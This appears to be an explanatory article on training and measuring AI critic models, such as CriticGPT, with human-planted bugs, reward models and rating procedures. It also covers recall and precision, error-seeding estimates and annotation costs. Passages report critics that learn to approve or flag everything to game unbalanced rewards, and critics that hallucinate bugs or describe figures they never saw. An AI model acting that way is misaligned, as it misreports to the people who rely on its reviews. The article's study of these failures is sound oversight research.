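For a good-or-bad label, the model reads one version of the function and outputs p, the probability that the code is good. The target is "good" for the original and "bad" for the tampered version. The usual penalty, log-loss, is −log p for good code and −log(1 − p) for bad code. Suppose a model can't distinguish the versions and gives each a 90% chance of being good. Its penalty is 0.11 on the original but 2.30 on the tampered version. It would do better to output 50% for both, with a penalty of 0.69 each. A model that detects the bug and outputs 90% for the original and 10% for the tampered version has a penalty of 0.11 on each. A model trained only on these labels can flag a suspicious answer but can't explain what is wrong with it.

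An answer preference pairs the original answer with the tampered one, and the model is trained to score the original higher. The example is valid as long as the edit made the answer worse. Both answers are to the same question, so the model can't do well just by recognising which questions are hard. Saunders and colleagues compare answers to the same question for this reason.

In a comparison of critiques, the model reads the question, the tampered answer and two critiques of it. One critique might explain that line 6 can shorten an interval, while the other asks for a description at the top of the function. The model is trained to score the first higher. This kind of example takes the most work, because the developer needs several critiques of each answer and someone to rate them.

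| Example | What the model reads | Target | Use at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique demonstration | Question and faulty answer | A person's explanation of the flaw | The 2022 critic, with natural flaws |
| Good-or-bad label | One version of the code | "Good" or "bad" | CriticGPT's discriminators |
| Answer preference | Question and both versions | Higher score for the original | A test in 2022, with honest and misleading summaries |
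| Comparison of critiques | Question, tampered answer and two critiques | Higher score for the better critique | CriticGPT's reward model |

### What OpenAI trained on

The contractors' explanations influenced CriticGPT through its reward model, which was trained on comparisons where each explanation appeared as the gold critique. CriticGPT started from the same partly trained model as ChatGPT, and none of the training steps that McAleese and colleagues list has it imitate the explanations.

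The 2022 critic did learn by imitation. Its training set included 15,277 critique tasks for summaries on a given topic, in which labelers critiqued answers written by a model. It is less clear whether the critic also trained on the misleading summaries that labelers wrote on purpose. Saunders and colleagues describe using those summaries in experiments, and published them with the results, separately from the training files. The experiments used only passages kept out of training. They do not say whether misleading summaries of other passages entered training, but nothing in their description suggests it.

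The researchers used the honest and misleading summaries as answer preferences in a test where a model had to pick the honest summary from each pair. They tried two ways of scoring the summaries. The first used the model's direct estimate of whether a summary had any flaws. In the second, the model wrote several critiques of the summary and estimated how helpful the best one was. The second method improved as the number of critiques grew, but it never did as well as the direct estimate.

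The same project collected data close to comparisons of critiques. Labelers marked model-written critiques as helpful or unhelpful, which produced 41,724 training tasks. They also ranked the helpful ones, but Saunders and colleagues did not use the rankings.

### Rating four critiques

In the CriticGPT procedure, the contractor who had just planted a bug saw four critiques of the tampered code at once, three from models and the gold critique. The contractor answered six questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7.

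| What the contractor judged | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the critique points out the planted bug | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
| Whether it misses any clear and severe problems | Missing problems | All problems mentioned |
| Whether it contains a nitpick | No | Yes |
| Whether it contains a fake problem | No | Yes |
| How concise it is | Very wordy | Very concise |
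| How good it is compared with the others | The worst critique | The best critique |

A 4 meant "I'm unsure" on every question except the last. Contractors who had planted several bugs answered the first question once for each bug. The form's term for a hallucinated bug is "fake problem". OpenAI told contractors to give high overall ratings to critiques that were accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of nitpicks. The form did not show where each critique came from, although contractors could presumably recognise a text they had just written.

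For the interval function, the ratings might look like this:

| Critique | Includes the planted bug | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Gold: line 6 can make a merged interval shorter | 7 | 7 |
| Model A: line 6 can make a merged interval shorter, and `last` is a poor name | 7 | 5 |
| Model B: the function needs a description at the top | 1 | 3 |
| Model C: the function crashes on an empty list, which is false | 1 | 1 |

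With n critiques there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four critiques give six. Here the gold critique beats A, B and C, A beats B and C, and B beats C. All six pairs come from one person's ratings, so they are not independent evidence. If the contractor misjudges one critique, the mistake can affect three of the six pairs.

Pairs are still more reliable than the raw ratings. McAleese and colleagues note that people rate more consistently within one comparison than across many. One contractor may give a decent critique a 4 and another a 6, but both may rank it above the same other critique.

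The published totals fit this account of the procedure. Dividing the number of tokens in the model-written critiques by their average length gives about three critiques for each tampered answer and four for each unmodified one. An unmodified answer has no gold critique, so a fourth model-written critique probably took its place.

### From ratings to a reward model

Developers usually train a reward model on such pairs with the same loss as for ordinary chat answers:

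L = −log σ(r(q, a, c₁) − r(q, a, c₂))

Here q is the question, a is the tampered answer, c₁ is the critique the contractor rated higher, and c₂ is the one rated lower. As with chat answers, r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which here gives the estimated probability that a contractor prefers c₁. The logarithm is natural, and training reduces the average of L over many pairs.

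If the reward model gives both critiques the same score, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the better critique 2 points higher, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores the worse one 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13.

OpenAI has not published the exact loss it used for CriticGPT, but McAleese and colleagues do give the formula they used to summarise contractors' preferences between critics. They gave each critic an Elo score, a rating best known from chess. If critics A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the estimated chance that a contractor prefers A's critique is 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). This is the logistic function, rescaled so that one point of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

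The researchers trained CriticGPT's reward model on all the critique comparisons and on as much of ChatGPT's ordinary comparison data as the computing budget allowed. They then trained the critic with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. The critic wrote critiques of the answers in the reward model's training set, and PPO made it more likely to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

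McAleese and colleagues trained the reward model on the overall rating, although contractors agreed most about whether a critique included the planted bug. Rewarding critiques only for including that bug would have encouraged long lists of complaints. They found that a critique with more claims is more likely to catch any particular bug, but also more likely to contain nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. With the overall rating, contractors can mark a critique down for such faults.

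### Contractors overrate their own critiques

Contractors usually rated their own gold critiques higher than independent raters did. They may have found the explanation clear because they already understood the bug, or they may have liked their own writing. The higher ratings matter because the gold critique appears in three of the six pairs.

If a contractor always ranks the gold critique first, the reward model may learn to prefer whatever gold critiques have in common. Gold critiques are less than half as long as model-written critiques of the same code, and most probably discuss only the planted bug, so the reward model could learn that short critiques with a single complaint are best. CriticGPT did become more concise than ChatGPT, averaging two to five comments per critique across the same four search settings, compared with ChatGPT's four to seven. The instruction to prefer concise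 critiques could also explain this difference, so it doesn't prove that the inflated ratings did any harm.

The remedy is to have the four critiques rated by a second contractor who sees the description of the planted bug but does not know which critique is the gold one. McAleese and colleagues made sure that nobody rated their own critiques in the evaluations, but they do not report replacing the inflated ratings in the training data. Re-rating everything would be expensive, but a developer can have a sample re-rated to measure the inflation. If it is large, the developer can drop the three pairs that include the gold critique and keep the other three.

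Contractors sometimes rated a model's critique as more helpful or comprehensive than their own. These ratings are especially credible because contractors are usually biased toward their own critiques.

### A known bug makes raters more consistent

Contractors agreed more often on which of two critiques was better when the code had a planted bug with a description than when the code was an ordinary low-rated answer. McAleese and colleagues measured this on pairs of critiques that two contractors had both rated, breaking ties at random. They show the rates only in a chart.

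Two things differ in this comparison. The description may have helped contractors agree, but planted bugs were also more severe on average than natural ones, which could have made the better critique more obvious. Showing the same tampered code to some raters with the description and to others without it would isolate the description's effect.

Saunders and colleagues report around 75% agreement on comparisons of critiques, about the same as for comparisons of answers. Suppose that one critique in each pair really is better and that each rater independently picks it with probability q. Two raters then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², because they can both be right or both be wrong. Under this model, 75% agreement implies that each rater is right about 85% of the time, while 60% agreement would imply about 72% and 90% agreement about 95%. Raising agreement from 60% to 90% would therefore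 cut the share of wrong labels from 28% to 5%, so a reward model would need fewer comparisons to learn what makes a critique good.

The samples published in 2022 include some inconsistent labels. One summary describes, in a single sentence, a story about a world with an eighth day. The critic repeatedly suggested mentioning a group called the Transitioners. A labeler marked "The answer could mention the Transitioners" as helpful, but "The answer should mention the Transitioners" as unhelpful. There may be some reason for the difference, but a model trained on both labels would mostly learn noise. If someone had deleted the Transitioners from a good summary and recorded why they mattered, the labeler would have had a basis for accepting both critiques.

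### Training without tampered answers

McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse on planted bugs than critics whose training included tampered code, which might be expected because they had never trained on any planted bugs. They also did much worse on natural bugs that raters had caught in ChatGPT's code. This is the most direct evidence that training on tampered code helps a critic find natural errors.

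The evidence has some weaknesses. GPT-4 scored these critics using the same questions that contractors answered, and the results were bad enough that the researchers did not present a human evaluation. They also give no figures. GPT-4 is from the same model family as the critics and may have scored some styles of critique higher, though style alone is unlikely to explain a large drop. The researchers limit the finding to their own computing budget.

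Some of the drop could also come from having fewer training examples. By the published totals, about 56% of the answers in the training set had been tampered with, although McAleese and colleagues describe tampered data as the large majority. Removing those answers without replacing them would leave less than half of the set, and the researchers don't report whether they gave both kinds of critic the same amount of data.

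They suspect that the lower agreement between raters caused this by producing a worse reward model, which is plausible but untested. Another possible cause is that many unmodified answers contain no severe bugs, so the critic had less practice at finding such bugs.

A separate experiment compared CriticGPT with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training on ordinary ChatGPT data. On natural bugs, CriticGPT reported a higher share of real problems and missed fewer of them, even without its search procedure. This supports training on critiques in general, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tampering because CriticGPT's data included critiques of unmodified answers.

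### Newer training on errors planted by people

A model can learn from human-planted errors without any change to its weights, the numbers that training normally adjusts. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) used the exam-based medical texts in MEDEC to improve the instructions given to a model. One model judged whether each text contained an error. A second model read the first model's mistakes, along with the faulty sentence and the correct version, and rewrote the instructions. This feedback includes much of what a flaw record contains.

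With the best instructions, the accuracy of GPT-5, a model from 2025, rose from 66.9% to 78.5% on the test texts. Accuracy also rose on the real hospital notes, from 57.6% to 72.9%, even though Myles and colleagues had not used any hospital notes to write the instructions. The method did not help the smallest models, which stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

In *MedRECT*, Iwase, Okuyama and Iwasawa (2025) trained Qwen3-32B, a freely downloadable model, on 5,538 Japanese and 2,439 English medical texts, with reasoning written by another model. After training, it was better at identifying the faulty sentence in both languages. The English test texts came from MEDEC and contained errors planted by people, while the errors in the Japanese test texts were planted automatically.

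Other developers train critics on errors that models make naturally. *DeepCritic* (2025) used 40,700 examples from an existing collection in which people had labeled the steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong. It also tried 14,200 examples with automatic labels. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trained a model to judge the work of coding agents, giving it +1 if its verdict matched the unit test result and −1 if it didn't.

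These methods avoid the work of planting errors, but they need an automatic check or a large collection of human labels. Rewarding only the verdict also ignores whether the critic rejected the code for the right reason, which a contractor's description of the error would help to check. OpenAI's later code reviewer also had dedicated training, but Trębacz and colleagues do not mention planted bugs in their account of it.

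### Traces of editing and neglected errors

Good-or-bad labels and answer preferences reward a model for recognising the edited version by any available clue. If contractors often plant bugs by deleting function calls such as `max`, the model could learn that code with fewer calls is worse. Comparisons of critiques carry less of this risk because the critiques being compared are all about the same tampered answer, so recognising that the answer was tampered with does not reveal which critique is better. A reward model could still learn to favour comments about lines that look edited.

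Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model may also recognise a labeler's writing style and guess how faulty that person's summaries tend to be. Tampered pairs reduce this problem because a model wrote most of the text in both versions.

CriticGPT's discriminators gave no sign of crude traces of tampering, but a developer can guard against subtler ones by including harmless edits labeled "good". In the interval function, a contractor could replace the original line 6 with an `if` statement that updates the end point only when the new one is larger. The code would look edited but still be correct, so a model that had learned to flag edits would wrongly flag it, and training would correct the error.

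The kinds of error that contractors plant also determine what a critic learns to report. CriticGPT learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, probably because of how contractors rated critiques. If contractors almost never plant time zone bugs, for example, a comment about time zones will rarely match the planted bug, and contractors may often mark it as a nitpick. The reward model then learns to give such comments low scores, and the critic stops making them, even when a time zone error is the most serious problem in the code.

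Medical errors can be just as unevenly distributed. In the English test set that Iwase and colleagues used, 98 of the 243 errors concern the diagnosis and 70 the choice of drug, but only two concern physical findings. In the Japanese set, 72 of the 367 errors concern physical findings. A critic trained on errors like the English ones would get little training in checking what the doctor reported from the examination.

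Besides asking contractors for the missing types of flaw, a developer can add natural flaws that raters have already found and described. OpenAI had a set of these and used it to test CriticGPT. The descriptions could also have served as references in training, although the training data would still lack errors that raters overlook.

### Critics that always find fault

If every answer in the training data is faulty, a critic can learn to report a problem every time. Suppose a model is trained to label answers good or bad, and one answer has features four times as common in sound answers as in faulty ones. If half of the training answers were faulty, a well-trained model would give this answer a 20% chance of being faulty. If 95% were faulty, it would give the same answer an 83% chance, because it would have learned that nearly all answers are bad.

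The obvious remedy is to include unmodified answers. CriticGPT's training set had roughly four of these for every five tampered ones. Saunders and colleagues made half of the answers wrong in their artificial tasks, such as adding numbers, when they trained the model to judge whether an answer had flaws. An even split favours neither verdict, but it may not match the share of faulty answers in actual use. If only 10% of real answers are faulty, the answer in the example has about a 3% chance of being faulty, not 20%. A developer who knows the real rate can correct the model's estimates for the difference.

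Unmodified answers are useful for comparing critiques even if nobody has screened them for natural flaws, because contractors can mark down a critique of any answer for a nitpick or a hallucinated bug. CriticGPT came to produce nitpicks and hallucinated bugs less often than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still consider its rate quite high.

Another remedy is to separate the decision to criticise from the critique. The 2022 critic first estimated whether an answer had flaws, and the researchers could then decide whether to ask for a critique. If they asked for one despite a low estimate, the critic still had to write something. In one sample that Saunders and colleagues published, the answer is a single sentence naming three approaches to instrumental accompaniment in Bach's motets. The model estimated only an 18% chance that this answer had a flaw. It wrote three critiques, including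 a suggestion to phrase the answer as a complete sentence, which it already was. A labeler marked all three as unhelpful.

A balanced mixture may not be enough if the rewards are unbalanced. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two small models to judge Python functions, half of them correct and half with bugs that a program had planted. A model could answer "correct" and receive a fixed reward b, even if the function had a bug. Or it could answer "buggy" and give a test input, which earned a reward r if it exposed a bug and nothing otherwise. On the tampered interval function, for example, [[1, 10], [2, 3]] would earn r, because the original function returns a different result.

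Let p be the chance that a model's input exposes the bug in a buggy function, and r the reward for exposing it. The average reward for reporting the bug is pr, and the reward for calling the function correct is b. In the experiments on code and on a logic task, models whose ratio pr/b was well below 1 learned to approve nearly everything. At a ratio of 2, the code models recognised correct programs about as often as before training. At a ratio of 3, they called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, even though reporting a bug in a correct program was never rewarded. Bottman and Oblomkov explain that learning to answer "buggy" on faulty programs carried over to correct ones.

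The reward in *SWE-Critix* could similarly encourage a model to reject everything if the data were unbalanced. If 80% of the agents' attempts failed their tests, a model that did this would earn an average of 0.6 out of 1 without reading any code. A developer can detect the problem by checking the model's verdicts on sound answers separately, since a combined score may hide it. For example, Iwase and colleagues used F1, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that are reported. On their Japanese texts, a model that reported an error every time would score 0.713, higher than several of the models they tested.

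How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the critic is for. Trębacz and colleagues weigh the benefit of a correct comment against the effort of checking it and the harm from a false alarm. Suppose that checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes ten more. If missing a real bug would lose an hour, a comment is worth making when it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If missing the bug would lose only 20 minutes, the chance has to be above 50%. They accept more false alarms when a critic checks code during another model's training, because the priority there is catching as many mistakes as possible. They recommend training a separate critic for that job.

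### Keeping both versions together

Before training, a developer sets aside some answers to test the critic later. The original and tampered versions of an answer have to go in the same set, either training or test. If the original interval function is in the training set with the label "good" and the tampered one is in the test set, the critic could flag line 6 only because it differs from the memorized original, without identifying what is wrong with it. With a random split that assigns 80% of individual answers to training, this could happen with about 80% of the tampered answers in the test set.

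All the critiques of an answer and all its planted bugs should also stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise, a reward model could be trained on a description of a bug and then tested on that bug. Other answers to the same question belong on that side too, since they often share code. Bottman and Oblomkov split their data by problem, with 545 problems for training and 181 for testing. Saunders and colleagues kept whole passages out of training, because labelers had written several questions about each one.

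A stricter split can show whether a critic has learned something more general. If the developer reserves some contractors' work for the test set, the critic can't benefit from learning their habits. The developer can also reserve an entire source of text. MEDEC includes its hospital notes only in the validation and test sets, so the instructions that Myles and colleagues developed on exam texts had to work on notes written for a different purpose.

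## Measuring reviewers with held-out planted flaws

Developers test a finished critic on a held-out set of answers, which they kept out of its training. If those answers contain planted flaws, developers can calculate the critic's recall, the share of the known flaws that it reported. They can't calculate its precision, the share of its reported flaws that are real, from planted flaws alone, because nobody has listed the natural flaws in the same answers.

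Suppose a test set contains 100 planted flaws and a critic writes 300 comments, 70 of which each describe a different planted flaw. Its recall is 70%. The other 230 comments may describe natural flaws or problems that don't exist, so its precision could be anything from 23% to 100%. Someone has to read comments to narrow this range, but a random sample is usually enough. If 60 out of 100 comments sampled from all 300 describe real flaws, precision is about 60%, give or take ten percentage points.

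Recall alone also rewards long critiques. If each comment had an independent 10% chance of describing a particular flaw, a critique with three comments would catch it 27% of the time, and one with 20 comments would catch it 88% of the time. A recall figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number of comments per critique.

### Readers with and without a critic

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues used planted flaws to measure how much a critic helps people. Labelers read a question about a passage and a summary that answered it, then wrote as many different criticisms as they could. The researchers chose long passages, of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, because they expected help to matter more there.

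Each question had three answers. The model wrote one, a labeler wrote an honest one, and the same labeler wrote a misleading one. Labelers reviewed each answer either without help or with up to eight critiques from the model, which made six combinations. A different person took each combination, and none of the six had read the passage before. Those with help saw the critiques ranked by the model's own estimate of their usefulness, and could copy one with a click and edit it. Labelers had no time limit and were told to spend long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time.

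The labelers who had written the misleading answers then checked whether the readers' criticisms covered the intended ones. Readers found 27% of the intended criticisms alone and 45% with help. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the 18-point gap is roughly two and a half times its own standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance.

Saunders and colleagues also checked whether readers with help had simply accepted whatever the model suggested. They asked the people who wrote the misleading answers to judge whether each criticism was valid. These writers accepted 73% of the criticisms from readers working alone and 71% from readers with help, so precision hardly changed while recall rose. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per answer. These figures imply that invalid criticisms also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per answer.

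Although the answers were written around a single deliberate flaw, some valid criticisms concerned other, unplanned problems. Readers working alone found 0.18 of these problems per answer and readers with help found 0.24, a difference smaller than its margin of error.

Before using planted flaws, the researchers tried to measure how much critiques help by asking people to compare answers, treating the combined judgement of five unaided people as the truth. Critiques written by humans made a single person measurably more accurate, but the gain from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers dropped this approach because it needed so much labeling. With a planted flaw, one person who knows what is wrong can replace the five.

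Saunders and colleagues also used the pairs of honest and misleading summaries in a test without human readers. A model had to pick the honest summary from each pair, and it did best by directly estimating whether each one had flaws. Judging a summary by its most helpful critique worked less well, which they suggest may be because the model's helpfulness scores favoured nitpicks over severe problems. They published the accuracies only as a graph. Guessing would be right half the time here, and a model can pass the test without being able to explain what is wrong with the misleading summary.

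### CriticGPT's catch rates

McAleese and colleagues held back some of their tampered code for testing. For most of the project, their main measure was the CBI rating on this code, a form of recall. Contractors also wrote their own critiques of the code. Other contractors then rated whether each critique included the planted bug, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

CriticGPT caught the most planted bugs, followed by an ordinary ChatGPT model prompted to write critiques, and both caught substantially more than the human reviewers. The researchers show these rates only in a chart. They also report that contractors preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

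The researchers also compared critics of different sizes, measured by the computing power used in pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text. Larger models missed fewer planted bugs. Extending this trend, the researchers estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT, even when CriticGPT ran without its search procedure. They call the extrapolation naive, and the models are now outdated. CriticGPT also had an advantage on this test because most of its training data contained planted bugs too.

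That advantage did not fully carry over to natural bugs. Without its search procedure, CriticGPT did better than the production version of ChatGPT on planted bugs but could be less thorough on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues attribute this to CriticGPT's caution, which gave it much higher precision but lower recall, and to its being trained with less computing power. A developer who tested only on planted bugs would have ranked the two models differently. It is therefore sensible to keep a second test set of natural flaws and not use it to make decisions during development.

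The planted bugs were also more severe than the natural ones and harder for people to find, so a low human score on them may understate how well people review ordinary code.

A single critic can have many recall scores. CriticGPT's search procedure, for example, has a setting that controls how strongly it favours critiques with more comments. As the researchers raised this setting, CriticGPT missed fewer severe problems but made more spurious complaints. On natural bugs, contractors working with CriticGPT achieved a better trade-off between the two than the model alone did at any setting. They were about as thorough as the model and invented fewer problems. The researchers did not know which balance would produce the best training data. To compare two critics fairly, a developer can adjust both to the same rate of false reports and then compare their recall.

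### A hundred errors in psychology papers

To test newer models, Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, ten in each, with help from the AI model Claude and without contractors. He first listed 62 types of error, from faulty statistics to unjustified claims about cause and effect. After his first batch proved too easy, he deleted things such as a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis needs and the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main outcome.

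Litvak then gave the papers to general-purpose models and to two commercial reviewing tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. A language model judged whether each comment matched a planted error. The table gives some of his results. The last column is the number of errors caught divided by the number of comments.

| System | Errors caught, out of 100 | Comments written | Errors caught per 100 comments |
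|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 17 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 21 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 24 |

The best system caught 71 errors but also wrote more than 400 comments that matched none of them. Some of those comments probably describe real weaknesses in the original papers, which Litvak did not assess. The last column therefore doesn't measure precision, and Reviewer3's lead in it doesn't show that its comments were more reliable. The systems with the highest recall generally wrote the most comments.

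The general-purpose models' pooled comments caught 91 errors, and adding the commercial tools' comments raised this to 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different models. Pooling also combines the reviewers' false complaints, which nobody counted.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the disclosures about preregistration, in which researchers record their plans before collecting data, and the statement that the paper reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. He reasonably argues that a careful reviewer would ask about unreported measures, but many sound papers lack such statements, so a reviewer who says nothing has not clearly made a mistake. Omissions are hard to score because a reviewer sees only the edited paper and has to work out what should have been there.

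Litvak says he spot-checked the errors and the matches between errors and comments, but did not read all ten papers closely or check all 100 errors by hand. If five of the planted errors were not real and no system reported them, the best score would rise from 71% to 75% (71 out of 95). Chance adds more uncertainty than this, because even if all 100 errors are real, a score of 71 is compatible with a true catch rate of roughly 61% to 79%. The gap between the top two rows is too small to mean much, and developers have upgraded their models since Litvak ran the tests.

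He also published the errors and acknowledges that this makes them unusable in future tests. Anyone who wants a fresh measurement can repeat the exercise on ten new papers.

### How much a reviewer is asked to report

Medical journals tested human reviewers in a similar way long before. In a 1998 trial at the *BMJ*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a human-written paper to study whether hiding authors' names, or asking reviewers to sign their reports, would improve peer review. According to *The Peer Review Process*, a later review of the subject, none of the reviewers found more than five.

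Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, described what appears to be the same trial in a 2015 article for Times Higher Education. By his account, 300 reviewers read a 600-word paper. The median reviewer found two errors, and a fifth of reviewers found none. In an earlier essay, *Peer review* (2006), Smith wrote that nobody had found all the errors in any of the *BMJ*'s studies of this kind, and that most reviewers had found only about a quarter.

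One of the reviewers, Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, later objected to this interpretation. She had told the editors that the paper had a number of fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable. She listed three and offered to send more, but the editors never asked. Smith replied in Times Higher Education that Greenhalgh had no evidence that other reviewers had done the same, and that the *BMJ* had run similar studies more than once.

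Smith may be right that most reviewers missed the errors. Greenhalgh's case still shows a weakness in the measurement, which counts the flaws a reviewer reports, not those they notice. A reviewer who only has to decide whether to publish a paper can stop at the first fatal flaw. The 2022 labelers were told to list every flaw, so their recall is easier to interpret.

Instructions affect models' scores too. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had a language model propose errors for 55 machine-learning papers, then kept 145 that a reviewer could detect because contradictory evidence remained in the paper. Two fairly old, freely downloadable models caught 12.1% of these errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when also told to check claims against the results, tables and figures. A developer comparing two critics therefore has to give both the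 same instructions, or give each the instructions that work best for it.

Alharbi counted an error as caught only if the review correctly identified where it was and what was wrong. A language model made these decisions. Alharbi rechecked 63 of them and agreed with 92%. A looser rule, such as accepting any comment about the right paragraph, would have given the same reviews higher scores.

The study also found that half of the reviews written without access to the figures described those figures anyway. Recall does not measure this serious fault, because a review can invent the contents of a chart and still receive full credit for finding a planted error elsewhere in the paper.

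Planted errors are better suited to comparing groups that do the same task under the same conditions. The *BMJ* used them in a trial of whether training helps reviewers, which Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) later analysed in more detail in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. The journal randomly assigned 607 reviewers to no training, a training CD-ROM, or the CD-ROM and a day of in-person teaching. Smith reports that training made little difference. Many reviewers probably left some flaws unreported, but this should have affected all three groups about equally.

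### Estimating how many natural flaws remain

Planted flaws can also help a developer estimate how many natural flaws a piece of work contains, including those nobody has found. This is called an error-seeding estimate. Suppose a developer plants 20 flaws in a large program, and a reviewer finds 16 of them along with 40 natural flaws. If the reviewer has found the same share of the natural flaws as of the planted ones, 80%, then the program contains 40 / 0.8 = 50 natural flaws, and about ten remain to be found.

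The method assumes that planted and natural flaws are equally easy to find. Let N be the true number of natural flaws, p the reviewer's chance of finding each one, and q their chance of finding each planted flaw. The reviewer will find about pN natural flaws. The calculation divides this by q, so the estimate is about N × p/q, which equals N only when p and q are equal.

When planted flaws are harder to find than natural ones, q is smaller than p and the estimate is too high. Suppose the program has 50 natural flaws and the reviewer finds 40, as before, but only ten of the 20 planted ones. The estimate is 40 × 20/10 = 80, so the developer will think 40 natural flaws remain when there are only ten. If the planted flaws are too easy to find and the reviewer finds 19 of them, the estimate is 42, and the developer will stop looking too early.

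Bugs planted as they were for CriticGPT would probably raise the estimate, since people found them harder than natural bugs. But that comparison included only natural bugs that a rater had already caught. Uncaught bugs may be harder still, which would lower the estimate. A developer can't tell which effect is larger without an independent way of finding the uncaught bugs.

Small numbers add further uncertainty. Finding 16 out of 20 planted flaws is compatible with a true catch rate of about 58% to 92%, which would put the total anywhere from 44 to 68. Finding 160 out of 200 narrows the range to between 47 and 54, but planting 200 flaws is a lot of work. Someone also has to check that the natural flaws the reviewer reports are real. If ten of the 40 reports are false alarms, the estimate should be 30 × 20/16, or about 38, not 50.

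The mix of planted flaws can distort the estimate even if each flaw is realistic. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of logic errors but only 10% of omissions, and the developer plants ten of each. The reviewer will find about half of the 20. If the program also has 90 natural logic errors and ten omissions, the reviewer will find about 82 of them, 81 logic errors and one omission. Doubling this gives an estimate of 164, but the true total is 100. Estimating each type separately gives the right total, because 81 divided by 0.9 is 90 and one divided by 0.1 is ten.

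Litvak considered a similar calculation to estimate how common different errors are in real papers. If reviewers catch only 10% of some type, the true number would be ten times what they find. He concluded it probably won't work yet, because there are types of error that no system catches. If reviewers find none of the planted flaws of some type, the calculation would divide by zero, and the developer can't estimate how many natural flaws of that type there are.

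## Cost, throughput and the choice between people and models

Nobody seems to have published the cost of having a contractor plant a flaw in an AI answer. The only working time McAleese and colleagues give for CriticGPT is a median of about 50 minutes for contractors to review an answer and write a critique of it. They do not report how long it took to plant a bug or what the contractors earned.

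The closest published price comes from BUMP, in which workers edited human-written news summaries. Ma and colleagues paid $0.50 per edit and put the wage at $15 an hour, so an edit took about two minutes. Few people can read a long news article that quickly, so workers probably skimmed. The 889 edits cost about $445. Qualification tests added $3 for each of 54 attempts, bringing the total to about 68 cents per edited summary. That figure excludes Amazon's fee, a pilot round and the time the researchers spent checking every edit by hand.

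### How much OpenAI collected

McAleese and colleagues do not state how many answers their contractors tampered with. Dividing the total length of the texts in their training data by the average length gives an estimate of about 7,300 tampered and 5,700 unmodified answers.

| Text | Total tokens | Average tokens | Number of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with tampered answers | 798,900 | 109.58 | 7,291 |
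| Tampered answers | 2.9 million | 395.80 | 7,327 |
| Human-written critiques of tampered answers | 916,000 | 125.89 | 7,276 |
| Questions with unmodified answers | 528,000 | 92.45 | 5,711 |
| Unmodified answers | 1.8 million | 313.41 | 5,743 |

The three results for tampered answers differ by less than 1%, so the estimate is fairly reliable, but it is still an inference. If the researchers counted an answer again each time a contractor compared critiques of it, the number of distinct answers is lower.

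Collection ran for "several months". If that means three to six months, contractors produced between 280 and 560 tampered answers a week.

### A budget for one accepted example

A developer can estimate the pay for each accepted example by adding up the time for every step and dividing by the share of examples that pass the checks:

C = w × (reading + editing + documenting + checking + comparing critiques) / a

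Here C is the cost, w is the hourly pay, the times are in hours, and a is the acceptance rate.

Current pay is easier to find than working times. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gives a median advertised rate of $60 an hour for coding work on 5 December 2026, based on 221 rates from 16 platforms. The site's *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $50 for all kinds of AI training work. The site earns commission on some of its links, and advertised pay may differ from what people receive. The AI company Cohere offers contractors in Canada 40 Canadian dollars an hour to review and debug code, and 30 for general annotation. Anthropic said it requires at least $16 an hour for data labellers, AFP (2025) reported. None of these figures includes the fee of a company that supplies the contractors.

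The times in the next table are assumptions. The checking times roughly follow *MRMR* (2025), a collection of expert questions that took ten minutes each to annotate and four to validate. The acceptance rate for summaries is slightly below 84%, the share of BUMP edits that introduced the requested type of error. The rate for code assumes that a bug is accepted only if a critic misses it at least once in three tries. If the critic catches each bug 80% of the time, about half of the bugs would pass.

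| | Short summary | Code answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read the question, the answer and any source | 4 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Plant the flaw | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Write the flaw record, with a test for code | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Check the flaw | 4 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Compare four critiques | 6 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Total | 20 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 50% |
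| Time per accepted example | 25 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Hourly pay | $50 | $60 |
| Pay per accepted example | $21 | $150 |

The summary probably costs less than this, because the $50 median includes specialists. At Cohere's rates, the summary would cost C$12.50 and the code answer C$100.

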